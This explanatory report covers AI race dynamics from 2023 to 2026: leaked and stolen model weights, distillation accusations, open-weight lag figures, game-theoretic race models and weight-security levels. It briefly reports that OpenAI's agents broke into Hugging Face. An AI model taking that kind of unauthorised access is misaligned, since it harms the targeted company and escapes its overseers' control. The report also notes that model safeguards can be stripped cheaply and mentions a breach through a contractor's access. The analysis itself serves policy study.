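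## Theft, distillation, open release and fast following, 2023 to 2026

Those experiments fixed the number of companies in advance, but in the real industry, weights, methods and capabilities have passed between developers in several ways since 2023. The known cases give some idea of whether this adds competitors.

### Stolen and leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case, as CyberScoop reported. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, this was the first time a major technology company's confidential model had leaked to the public. In a letter to Meta, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks and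 argued that the company should have expected the model to spread.

The LLaMA leak was quick and complete. The largest version takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download it in about three hours.

The LLaMA case was a leak, since Meta didn't intend the public to have the weights, but it wasn't theft in the sense of taking something that a developer had kept to itself. There is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's systems. Meta had already given copies to outsiders, and whoever posted the link was presumably one of them or knew one of them. The case therefore doesn't contradict Bengio and colleagues, who found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025.

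Alper reported in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that there were still few known cases of stolen weights in the autumn of 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic had described many cases of distillation. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, had just asked five American companies for data on every known attempt to access their weights illegally. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead instantly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise warns that stolen weights could erase years of advantage and make the race worse.

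Both warnings are plausible for the stolen model but less so for the thief's next one, because the weights don't come with the training data, the code or the people who remember which experiments failed. After the LLaMA leak, people used the model to automate conversations on Tinder, but no recipient is known to have become a frontier developer because of the leak. Even for the stolen model, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more cautious prediction, that a thief would get full use of it at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases but not all.

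The LLaMA leak is a weak test, however. LLaMA wasn't the most capable model of its time, and most of the people who downloaded it had far less computing power than a frontier developer. The case would be very different if a government with large data centres secretly stole a leading model.

### Leaked methods and departing staff

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists what the files covered, including Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The list includes no model weights. In 2023 Ding founded a Chinese start-up called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the indictment's excerpt from a company document, which mentioned experience with Google's platform and added that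 "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

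Files like these can stay useful for longer than a set of model weights, because a developer needs a supercomputer for every model it trains. But they take much longer to put to use, since someone with a chip design still has to find a factory that can make the chip. Zhisuan would have needed thousands of chips and the money to run them before it could train a large model, and it never became a known frontier developer.

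Employees who lawfully change jobs can have a larger effect. The best example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which went on to raise many billions of dollars. In a simulated network attack that British researchers ran in 2026, a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic achieved the two best results. The knowledge these employees brought from OpenAI clearly helped create a viable competitor, but only because investors supplied the computing power.

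### Distillation

A student model has usually completed the first and most expensive stage of training, learning from trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), before a developer trains it on a teacher's answers. Distillation then adds skills such as writing software or solving a problem in steps, but the student can learn only what the teacher's answers reveal.

OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 of distilling its models, soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese developers had used over 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* in September 2026, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and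 Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The Chinese government denies the accusations.

Some distillation probably took place, but there are reasons to doubt how much it explains. The agencies list GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. They may mean later versions of the two models, but the original R1 can't have been trained on GPT-5's outputs. They also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The two models came out only weeks apart in the summer of 2026, so this data presumably entered K3's training near the end.

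The amounts of text are also small compared with a full training run. If each exchange yields 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of a first training stage of 2 trillion. But 16 billion well-chosen tokens would help a great deal after that stage, and Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from work done then.

The share of these models' progress that comes from distillation is a guess until somebody trains one of them both with and without the distilled data and publishes the comparison. Outsiders can't check the American figures either, because they don't have the companies' records.

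A student model distilled from several teachers can top a combined ranking without being able to do anything new. The agencies say that the Chinese companies try to distil the best capabilities of each American model. Suppose that one teacher scores 80 in programming and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 80. A student that reaches 90 percent of the better teacher's score in each subject gets 72 in both. Its average is 72, while each teacher's is 70, although the student is best at neither subject.

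A copier has a harder time staying ahead because it can learn only from models that have already been released. If the leader tests each model for three months before release, and the copier then needs two months to collect the model's answers and train on them, the copier's new model will be at least five months behind the leader's latest internal model unless the copier also does its own research.

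### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would get by stealing them. It usually keeps the training code and data private, but it can't take the weights back. Bengio and colleagues observe that Chinese developers have become especially important suppliers of open-weight models.

Businesses have made good use of open-weight models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from Moonshot, as Yeni Şafak reported, and so got a competitive product without paying for the first stage of training. But a company that builds on the best open-weight model starts as far behind the frontier as that model is. To lead, it would have to train the next base model itself. Otherwise it has to wait for a developer such as Moonshot, which may not always publish its models. An investigation by the House Homeland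 Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

Open release can be dangerous even if it doesn't add a contender. The committees' Republican chairmen write that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from the strongest model of this kind. They also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Openness also helps defenders. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight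 models to investigate because the guardrails on closed ones had blocked the work.

### Imitation after a public demonstration

A developer can help its rivals by revealing little more than that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on a number of benchmarks. Rivals learned from the preview that this kind of training was worth paying for, which saved them some failed experiments, but they got no weights or data from it. DeepSeek could respond quickly because it already had a good base model, skilled staff and computers. A start-up without these could have done little with what it learned from o1.

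If OpenAI's accusation is correct, R1 also relied partly on distillation, so those four months don't measure imitation alone. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House chairmen, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai presumably couldn't copy many of its answers. But the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI accuses Z.ai of distilling other American models, so those five months may not measure imitation alone either.

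### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure a follower's lag by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 for cyber skills only. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks, a lag of four months. The lag was about seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. For most of 2025, AISI had put the lag at six to ten months.

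Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models generally lagged by about four months. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, scored about as well on Epoch's cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| What researchers measured | Follower | Lag behind the best closed models |
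|---|---|---|
| General ability, 2025 | Best open-weight models | Up to a year |
| General ability, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | About 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, later in 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag has clearly shrunk since 2025, but whether it was still shrinking in late 2026 is less clear. The latest cyber estimate is no lower than AISI's, although the two come from different tests. The House chairmen write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but the lag in their own example, the comparison with Mythos Preview, is five months.

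These figures compare models that each side has shown to others. If the leader has a better model that it hasn't released, the real gap is larger. But the AISI figures may be slightly too high, because the institute didn't tune the open-weight models for its tests.

Measuring a lag in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's K3 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, K3 32.2 percent and GLM-5.2 24.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20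 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did. In the simulated network attack, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of who is ahead, but the public versions of those models would help an attacker less than the tested versions would.

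### What a smaller computing budget does to the lag

Part of the lag may have nothing to do with secrets. Suppose that the leader's spending on training grows 3.5-fold a year, which is how fast Bengio and colleagues think training costs are rising, and that a follower always spends a fixed share ρ of what the leader spends. If ability depended only on spending, the follower would reach each level L years after the leader, where

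ρ · 3.5^L = 1, so L = ln(1/ρ) / ln 3.5.

Training methods improve too. Suppose that better methods triple what each dollar achieves every year, and that both developers always have the same methods. The leader's effective spending then grows by a factor of 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 a year, and L becomes ln(1/ρ) / ln 10.5.

| Follower's spending, as a share of the leader's | Lag if only spending matters | Lag if both also share improving methods |
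|---|---|---|
| One half | 6.6 months | 3.5 months |
| One third | 10.5 months | 5.6 months |
| One tenth | 22 months | 12 months |

In the last column, a follower with a third to a half of the leader's budget would be about four to six months behind, close to the lags researchers have measured. Chinese developers with budgets of that size could have got where they are without distillation. If they spend only a tenth as much as the leaders, distillation or better research must have saved them several months. Their true budgets aren't public, and the published figures are hard to interpret because the House chairmen report that the developers receive state funds and subsidised computing.

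Keeping methods secret would lengthen the follower's lag, but by less than the delay in learning them. If the follower learned of each improvement six months late, it would fall only about three months further behind, because spending drives the rest of its progress. Copying every method at once can't eliminate the lag as long as the follower has less computing power. A follower with a third of the leader's budget could catch up only if its methods were three times as efficient as the leader's, and it can't get such methods by copying the leader. American limits on chip exports to China matter because they hold down the share ρ.

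The calculation treats ability as a single quantity that rises at a steady rate with spending. A developer with a small budget can do better on one skill than the calculation implies by concentrating its spending there.

### Contenders, or followers who cannot lead

At least one follower has taken the lead on one measure. Within hours of its launch in July 2026, Moonshot's K3 reached first place on the coding leaderboard of Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* notes that no Chinese model had done so before. Moonshot also claims that K3 beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Some observers took these results as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy American models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, described K3 as a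 genuinely capable model.

But Moonshot concedes that K3 is behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. K3 ranked first in coding in the same month that it did poorly on the Chrome flaws, so strength in everyday programming evidently doesn't carry over to the hardest security work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tracked the cyber skills of American and Chinese models since early 2025, and found that the Chinese models improved throughout but were always behind.

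A contender can be viable without being ahead, however, as long as it keeps competing and its rivals respond. The leading Chinese developers keep competing despite heavy losses, and Americans are responding. After K3's launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. In the models described earlier, such responses are how a contender makes a race more dangerous, even if the leader overestimates the contender's chances.

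Whether that response is justified depends on what would happen if the leaders stopped. A follower that is four to seven months behind and does its own research would pass them in about that time, so a leader that needed the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example might lose its place. But a follower that depended on distillation would slow down as it approached the leaders' last models, because it would soon have nothing new to learn from. If the three agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, the leaders can pause for longer than the measured lag suggests, which weakens the argument that an American pause would give China the lead.

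The evidence fits something between the two. R1 appeared before many of the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied, and Moonshot must have trained most of K3 before Fable 5 came out, so both companies can evidently do much on their own. Neither has shown that it can lead. They are best described as fast followers that would become serious contenders for the lead if the leaders stopped for half a year or more. Copying has probably shortened their lag, but they also had their own staff and computers. No known case shows copying alone turning a company without these into a contender.

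## Market structure when all developers share one catastrophe risk, 2026

A follower that became a serious contender would give every other developer one more rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) and Gan (2026) both model how additional rivals affect a race in which a single catastrophe would ruin every competitor. Both find that the race becomes more dangerous, but they add the rivals differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide existing resources among more firms, while Gan adds labs that bring their own computers.

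### Dividing a fixed pool

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, and spending on safety makes a disaster less likely if it does. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share on speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

A simplified example with invented figures behaves in the same way. Suppose that n firms each spend a share σ of their resources on speed, and that the winner's AGI causes a disaster with probability q = σ/2. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Before anyone knows who will win, the arrival of AGI is therefore worth

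u = (1 − q)/n − q

to each firm. Let r be the discount rate and A the combined hazard rate at which the firms reach AGI. In equilibrium,

(1 − q)(n − 1)/n + u·r/(r + A) = 2q.

The first term is a firm's gain from taking the prize from its rivals. The second is its gain from bringing AGI forward, and the right-hand side is its loss from the extra danger. A lone firm has no rivals, so its first term is zero. In the table, r is 5 percent a year, and each unit of resources a firm puts into speed adds 5 percentage points a year to A.

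| Firms | 3 units in total: share spent on speed | 3 units in total: chance of disaster | 3 units in total: value of AGI to each firm (u) | 1 unit per firm: chance of disaster | 10 units per firm: chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 0.67 | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 23% | 0.16 | 23% | 21% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 55% | 27% | −0.15 | 28% | 29% |

If six firms share the three units instead of one firm having them all, the chance of disaster rises from 17 to 27 percent, and the average wait for AGI falls from 20 years to 12.

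### The critical market size

With six firms, each would be better off if nobody ever built AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in their model, a small number of firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but once the number exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect to lose. In the simplified example, the critical size is three, and it would be four if each firm lost half as much in a disaster.

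Dziuda, one of the paper's authors, told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that firms would still race because a disaster would harm them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. In the example, a firm that stayed out while the others raced would expect −0.27 when AGI arrived, compared with −0.15 if it raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that competitors undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. It cites major AI labs' closure of their safety teams as evidence, although a company can have other reasons for reorganising its research.

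The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. In the last two columns of the table, giving every firm ten times the resources lowers the chance of disaster with one or two firms, leaves it unchanged with three and raises it with six. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the effect changes direction at the critical size.

The second term of the equation shows why, at least in the simplified example. Below the critical size, firms want AGI soon, so they have an extra reason to spend on speed. If all of them have more resources, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so each gains less by hurrying and can spend a larger share on safety. Above the critical size, firms would like AGI to come later, which restrains them a little. Extra resources weaken that restraint because AGI will then come soon whatever a firm does, so holding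 back delays it less.

The effect is large for a lone firm, whose risk falls from 21 to 12 percent, but small for six firms, whose risk rises by one percentage point. A cap on computing power might therefore raise risk in a very small field more than it would lower it in a crowded one. But the sizes of these changes come from the invented figures, and only their directions match the paper.

Not every additional competitor is harmful. UChicago Harris reports that adding a government project that put safety first could reduce the risk in the model, partly because private firms would respond by being more careful.

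As Fudenberg and Koh point out, firms in this model decide only once, so they can't start by racing and then slow down when a rival does.

### What a month is worth to a lab

Each of Gan's labs also chooses only once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. It keeps that share throughout a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A further 5 percent of its computing power goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

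A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's business. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business worth B and one of them also wins a prize Π. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating that rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much arriving early affects who wins. With Gan's value of 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

Every lab in this contest has some chance of winning, so there is no sharp line between viable contenders and the rest. At the same κ, a lab two years behind two equal leaders still wins about 8 percent of the time. If a leak cut its delay to six months, it would win 24 percent of the time.

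How hard labs race depends on what they gain from speed and how much of the added danger they count. Suppose there are N identical labs, and let v be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard would rise if all of them arrived a month earlier. If only one lab does so, then:

- The cumulative hazard rises by v/N, because Gan assumes that each lab accounts for an equal part of it.
- The lab's rewards come a month sooner, which is worth a proportion r of them.
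- Its chance of winning rises by κ(N − 1)/N². The lab was expecting Π/N + B, so its expected winnings rise by a proportion κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The lab stops speeding up when the first effect equals the sum of the other two. Multiplying through by N gives

v = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by at least this much. A common rule sets the same research share for every lab, so they all arrive together and no lab's odds change. The rule accounts for the whole hazard, so its hurdle is only r.

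In Gan's main case, N is 3, r is 0.25 percent a month and π is one half. Discounting then adds 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle, the hazard externality adds 0.5 and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. The total is 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

### The source of the probabilities

Gan assumes that three labs race through an 18-month takeoff period with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. All three figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example" and describes its authors as highly uncertain. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to match. The contest looks so important in the main case partly because κ accounts for whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't explain.

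The results are sensitive to κ. If κ were halved, so that being early mattered half as much, the risk with three labs would fall from 75 percent to 49 percent, slightly below the 53 percent that Gan finds for two labs at the original κ. Making the prize depend less on speed would reduce the risk about as much as removing a competitor.

Gan also removes the two causes of racing one at a time. Without the contest, the risk falls to 12 percent. If the contest remains but each lab counts all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent. Under a common rule, it is 6 percent. The two causes reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

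A second version starts from a 25 percent risk, which a common rule lowers to about 4 percent. Removing only the contest lowers the risk to about 10 percent, and making labs count their full hazard instead lowers it to about 8 percent, so the externality is the larger problem in this version. The method fails in some other versions. For example, if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50 percent share.

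The paper is a preprint by one economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and code and checked the output. The probabilities show how the paper's model behaves when its inputs change, and they can't be used to estimate the danger from real companies.

### Why more labs race harder

The table shows Gan's main case for different numbers of labs. The hurdle is one lab's gain from arriving a month earlier (second column) divided by the part of its own hazard that it counts (third column).

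| Labs | Gain from a month, to one lab | Part of its hazard it counts | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 1/2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 1/3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 1/4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

5 percent always goes to safety, which limits the research share. The share reaches that limit with four labs, so a fifth lab adds no risk in this version.

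A lab's gain from a month of speed hardly changes as more labs join, because two effects nearly cancel out. An extra rival gives the lab someone else to take customers from, but it also makes the prize a smaller share of the industry's total value. The hurdle therefore rises almost entirely because each lab takes a smaller part of the hazard into account.

That part shrinks because Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard stays constant at any given research share, so a fourth lab reduces the hazard from each of the other three by a quarter. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives and doesn't claim that a real newcomer adds no danger. If a newcomer runs its own dangerous experiments, there is no obvious reason why the other labs' experiments should become safer.

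Gan therefore also considers a version in which each lab brings its own fixed hazard. A lab then always counts a third of the hazard measure used to set the hurdle, however many rivals it has, and the hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)·Π/(Π + NB).

With the same values as before, this is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Each lab races hardest when there are three. With five labs, each chooses the same research share as it would with two, but together they create two and a half times the cumulative hazard. Interpolating between Gan's published results puts the total risk at roughly 55 percent with two labs and 87 percent with five.

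Total risk rises in both versions. If the total hazard is fixed, risk rises because newcomers make every lab less careful. If each lab adds its own hazard, risk rises because there are more labs, and a rule that made the existing labs more careful would leave much of the added risk in place.

### Shared resources or new ones

A new competitor may divide the industry's existing resources or add to them, depending on where its own resources come from. If a regulator broke up a large AI company, the new firms would divide its staff and computers. A company that obtains leaked methods and already owns its chips adds to the industry's total resources. Anthropic did some of both, since its founders left another lab but its investors supplied new money.

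In the simplified example, six firms with one unit of resources each run a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, almost the same as six firms that share three units. But the firms with more resources reach AGI in about 6 years on average instead of 12. The extra resources mainly shorten the time available to governments and outside researchers, which the firms' payoffs don't include.

Gan's equations suggest that dividing computers among more labs can also slow the race. In that model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of progress. If a lab had a quarter of its former computing power and used the same share for research, its takeoff period would last about 27 months instead of 18. The split would give safety research more time, unless the new labs raised their research shares enough to offset the slowdown. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that dividing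 a pool increases total speed, so the two models may give different results for a breakup. Their results are closer for the most important kind of leak, which reaches a developer with idle or badly used computers, because it adds a competitor without taking anything from the others.

When chip factories can't meet demand, a newcomer with leaked methods has to outbid existing labs for chips, so the result is closer to a fixed supply divided among more labs.

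### If every finding were public

Gan's most surprising result is that labs slow down as much as they would under a common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately, so that none can get ahead. Each lab's research then advances the frontier for all of them. With N labs, one lab's contribution has 1/N of the effect of a joint increase on both the shared hazard and the arrival date. Each lab therefore weighs v/N against r/N and slows down until v = r, the same condition as under a common rule. The average research share falls to 0.06 percent, and the takeoff period lasts 69 months.

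According to Gan, real releases fall short of this in three ways. Labs publish late, which gives them a head start. They keep some research private, which can still put them ahead. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Delaying publication may do more damage than it seems to. Suppose two labs are level and make the same discoveries at about the same time. If each publishes its findings six months late, the other learns nothing because it has already made the same discoveries. Publication then limits how far ahead a lab can get, but a lead of a few weeks is worth as much as it would be without publication.

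Gan doesn't work out a case between complete secrecy and complete openness, but the derivation extends to one. Suppose that when a lab's research brings its own arrival forward by a month, leaks immediately bring each rival's forward by a fraction f of a month. The lab's lead grows by only 1 − f, and its research now also adds to the hazard at the other N − 1 labs. The hurdle becomes

[Nr + κ(1 − f)(N − 1)π] / [1 + f(N − 1)].

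| Part of each gain that leaks at once | Hurdle with 3 labs | Hurdle with 4 labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| 25% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All | 0.25% | 0.25% |

If leaks bring in a fourth lab but pass on a tenth of every gain, the hurdle is 7.4 percent, below the 8.3 percent that three labs face without leaks. On these assumptions, steady leakage slows the labs more than the additional rival speeds them up. Reinganum found a similar result for patent races with free imitation.

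However, the calculation makes the favourable assumptions that leaks are immediate, flow equally in every direction and are expected. Most known cases are very different. A thief or a company that distils another's model gives nothing back, and does so months later than the original developer. A single unexpected theft that creates a fourth contender passes on no later findings, so the hurdle rises from 8.3 to 10.6 percent. If each lab poses a separate risk, the fourth also adds danger even when the others slow down.

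### One lab's restraint and a common rule

The model suggests that one lab slowing down alone achieves about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Its rivals' response | Risk if only one lab slows | Risk under a common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
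| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down from an initial 50 percent in all three rows, but they still account for most of the risk. The restrained lab gives up most of its chance of winning.

If one lab slows down slightly, each of its rivals becomes more likely to win, and they may respond by speeding up. When the prize is very large compared with the rest of a rival's business, better odds give it more to lose in a catastrophe, so it slows down too. When the prize is smaller, better odds mainly increase the reward for going faster. Gan finds that the dividing line for small changes is Π/B = N(N − 2), where Π is the prize, B is the value of the rest of a lab's business and N is the number of labs. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of the business,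 and with four only if it is worth more than eight times as much. Adding labs therefore makes it harder for one lab to get the others to slow down by doing so itself.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, according to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to slower and safer development should lead its competitors to slow down, and all of them can end up better off. According to Gan's results, whether this happens depends on the size of the prize and the number of rivals, neither of which anyone can measure well.

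Voluntary safety agreements have a related weakness. In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's analysis, if such audits made every lab raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, using computers that had served customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4 percent.

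The common rule in these comparisons almost stops capability research and lengthens the takeoff period by more than four years. If the rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the risk would fall only to 47 percent. The rule also maximizes the labs' joint profits without counting harm to anyone else, so a government that cared about the public might want an even slower pace.

A rule that bound only American labs would leave their foreign rivals free to continue. The AI Futures Project argues that such a rule would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

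## Keeping the field small as a safety goal

In Gan's model, a shared limit on research lowers the risk far more than removing a competitor does. No such limit is in force, so some people hope to reduce the danger by restricting how many developers can compete. With fewer viable competitors, each developer has less reason to hurry. A developer with a wide lead can stop for safety work and still finish first. Fewer developers would also have to sign and keep any agreement to slow down.

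### What a lead can buy

If the leader is six months ahead and the nearest follower keeps up its speed, the leader can pause for six months before it loses first place. A follower that partly depends on copying the leader would slow down during the pause. A six-month lead would then allow an eight-month pause if a quarter of the follower's progress comes from copying, and a year-long pause if half does.

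The number of followers matters because nobody knows exactly how fast each one is moving. If each has an independent 20 percent chance of overtaking the leader during the pause, the leader's chance of staying ahead is 80 percent with one follower, 51 percent with three and 33 percent with five. A single theft of the leader's weights could end the pause early, so reasons to keep the field small are usually also reasons to improve security.

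### Whom to keep out

Supporters of the argument disagree about whom to exclude. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, worry that as powerful AI spreads, more actors will be able to work at the frontier and a coordinated pause will become harder. They favour strong security because theft would let more actors compete. But they want a small field to help stop the race, and they reject a single American project that tries to win it. They concede that such a project would leave the government with fewer developers to coordinate if it later wanted a halt. They rate the risk of misuse as high under today's light regulation and low under such a project, but they rate the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as rising from medium to high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases.

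In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. They don't try to reduce the number of superpowers with capable AI, and they expect a rival to sabotage any project that seeks a monopoly. Since terrorist groups aren't viable contenders, this policy would prevent misuse but change little about the race among the leaders.

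Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his argument that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Amodei similarly proposed in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies gain an advantage by building AI quickly and delaying its adversaries' access to chips.

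AI companies have also said that their caution depends on their rivals. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead. These statements support the argument for a wide lead, but they also give each company an excuse to be less cautious, because it judges for itself how far ahead it is.

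### Security of weights and methods

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own staff |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies |
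| 5 | Plausibly, most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them only has to pay to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to guard than methods, because they fill terabytes of storage and few employees need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's design.

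*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading companies at roughly level 3. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model this way is different from copying its weights, but the breach suggests that even a restricted release is hard to control.

The estimate of level 3 is hard to check. Brundage (2026) writes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels but doesn't specify the measures for reaching them. The company left them out because it expects them to change substantially.

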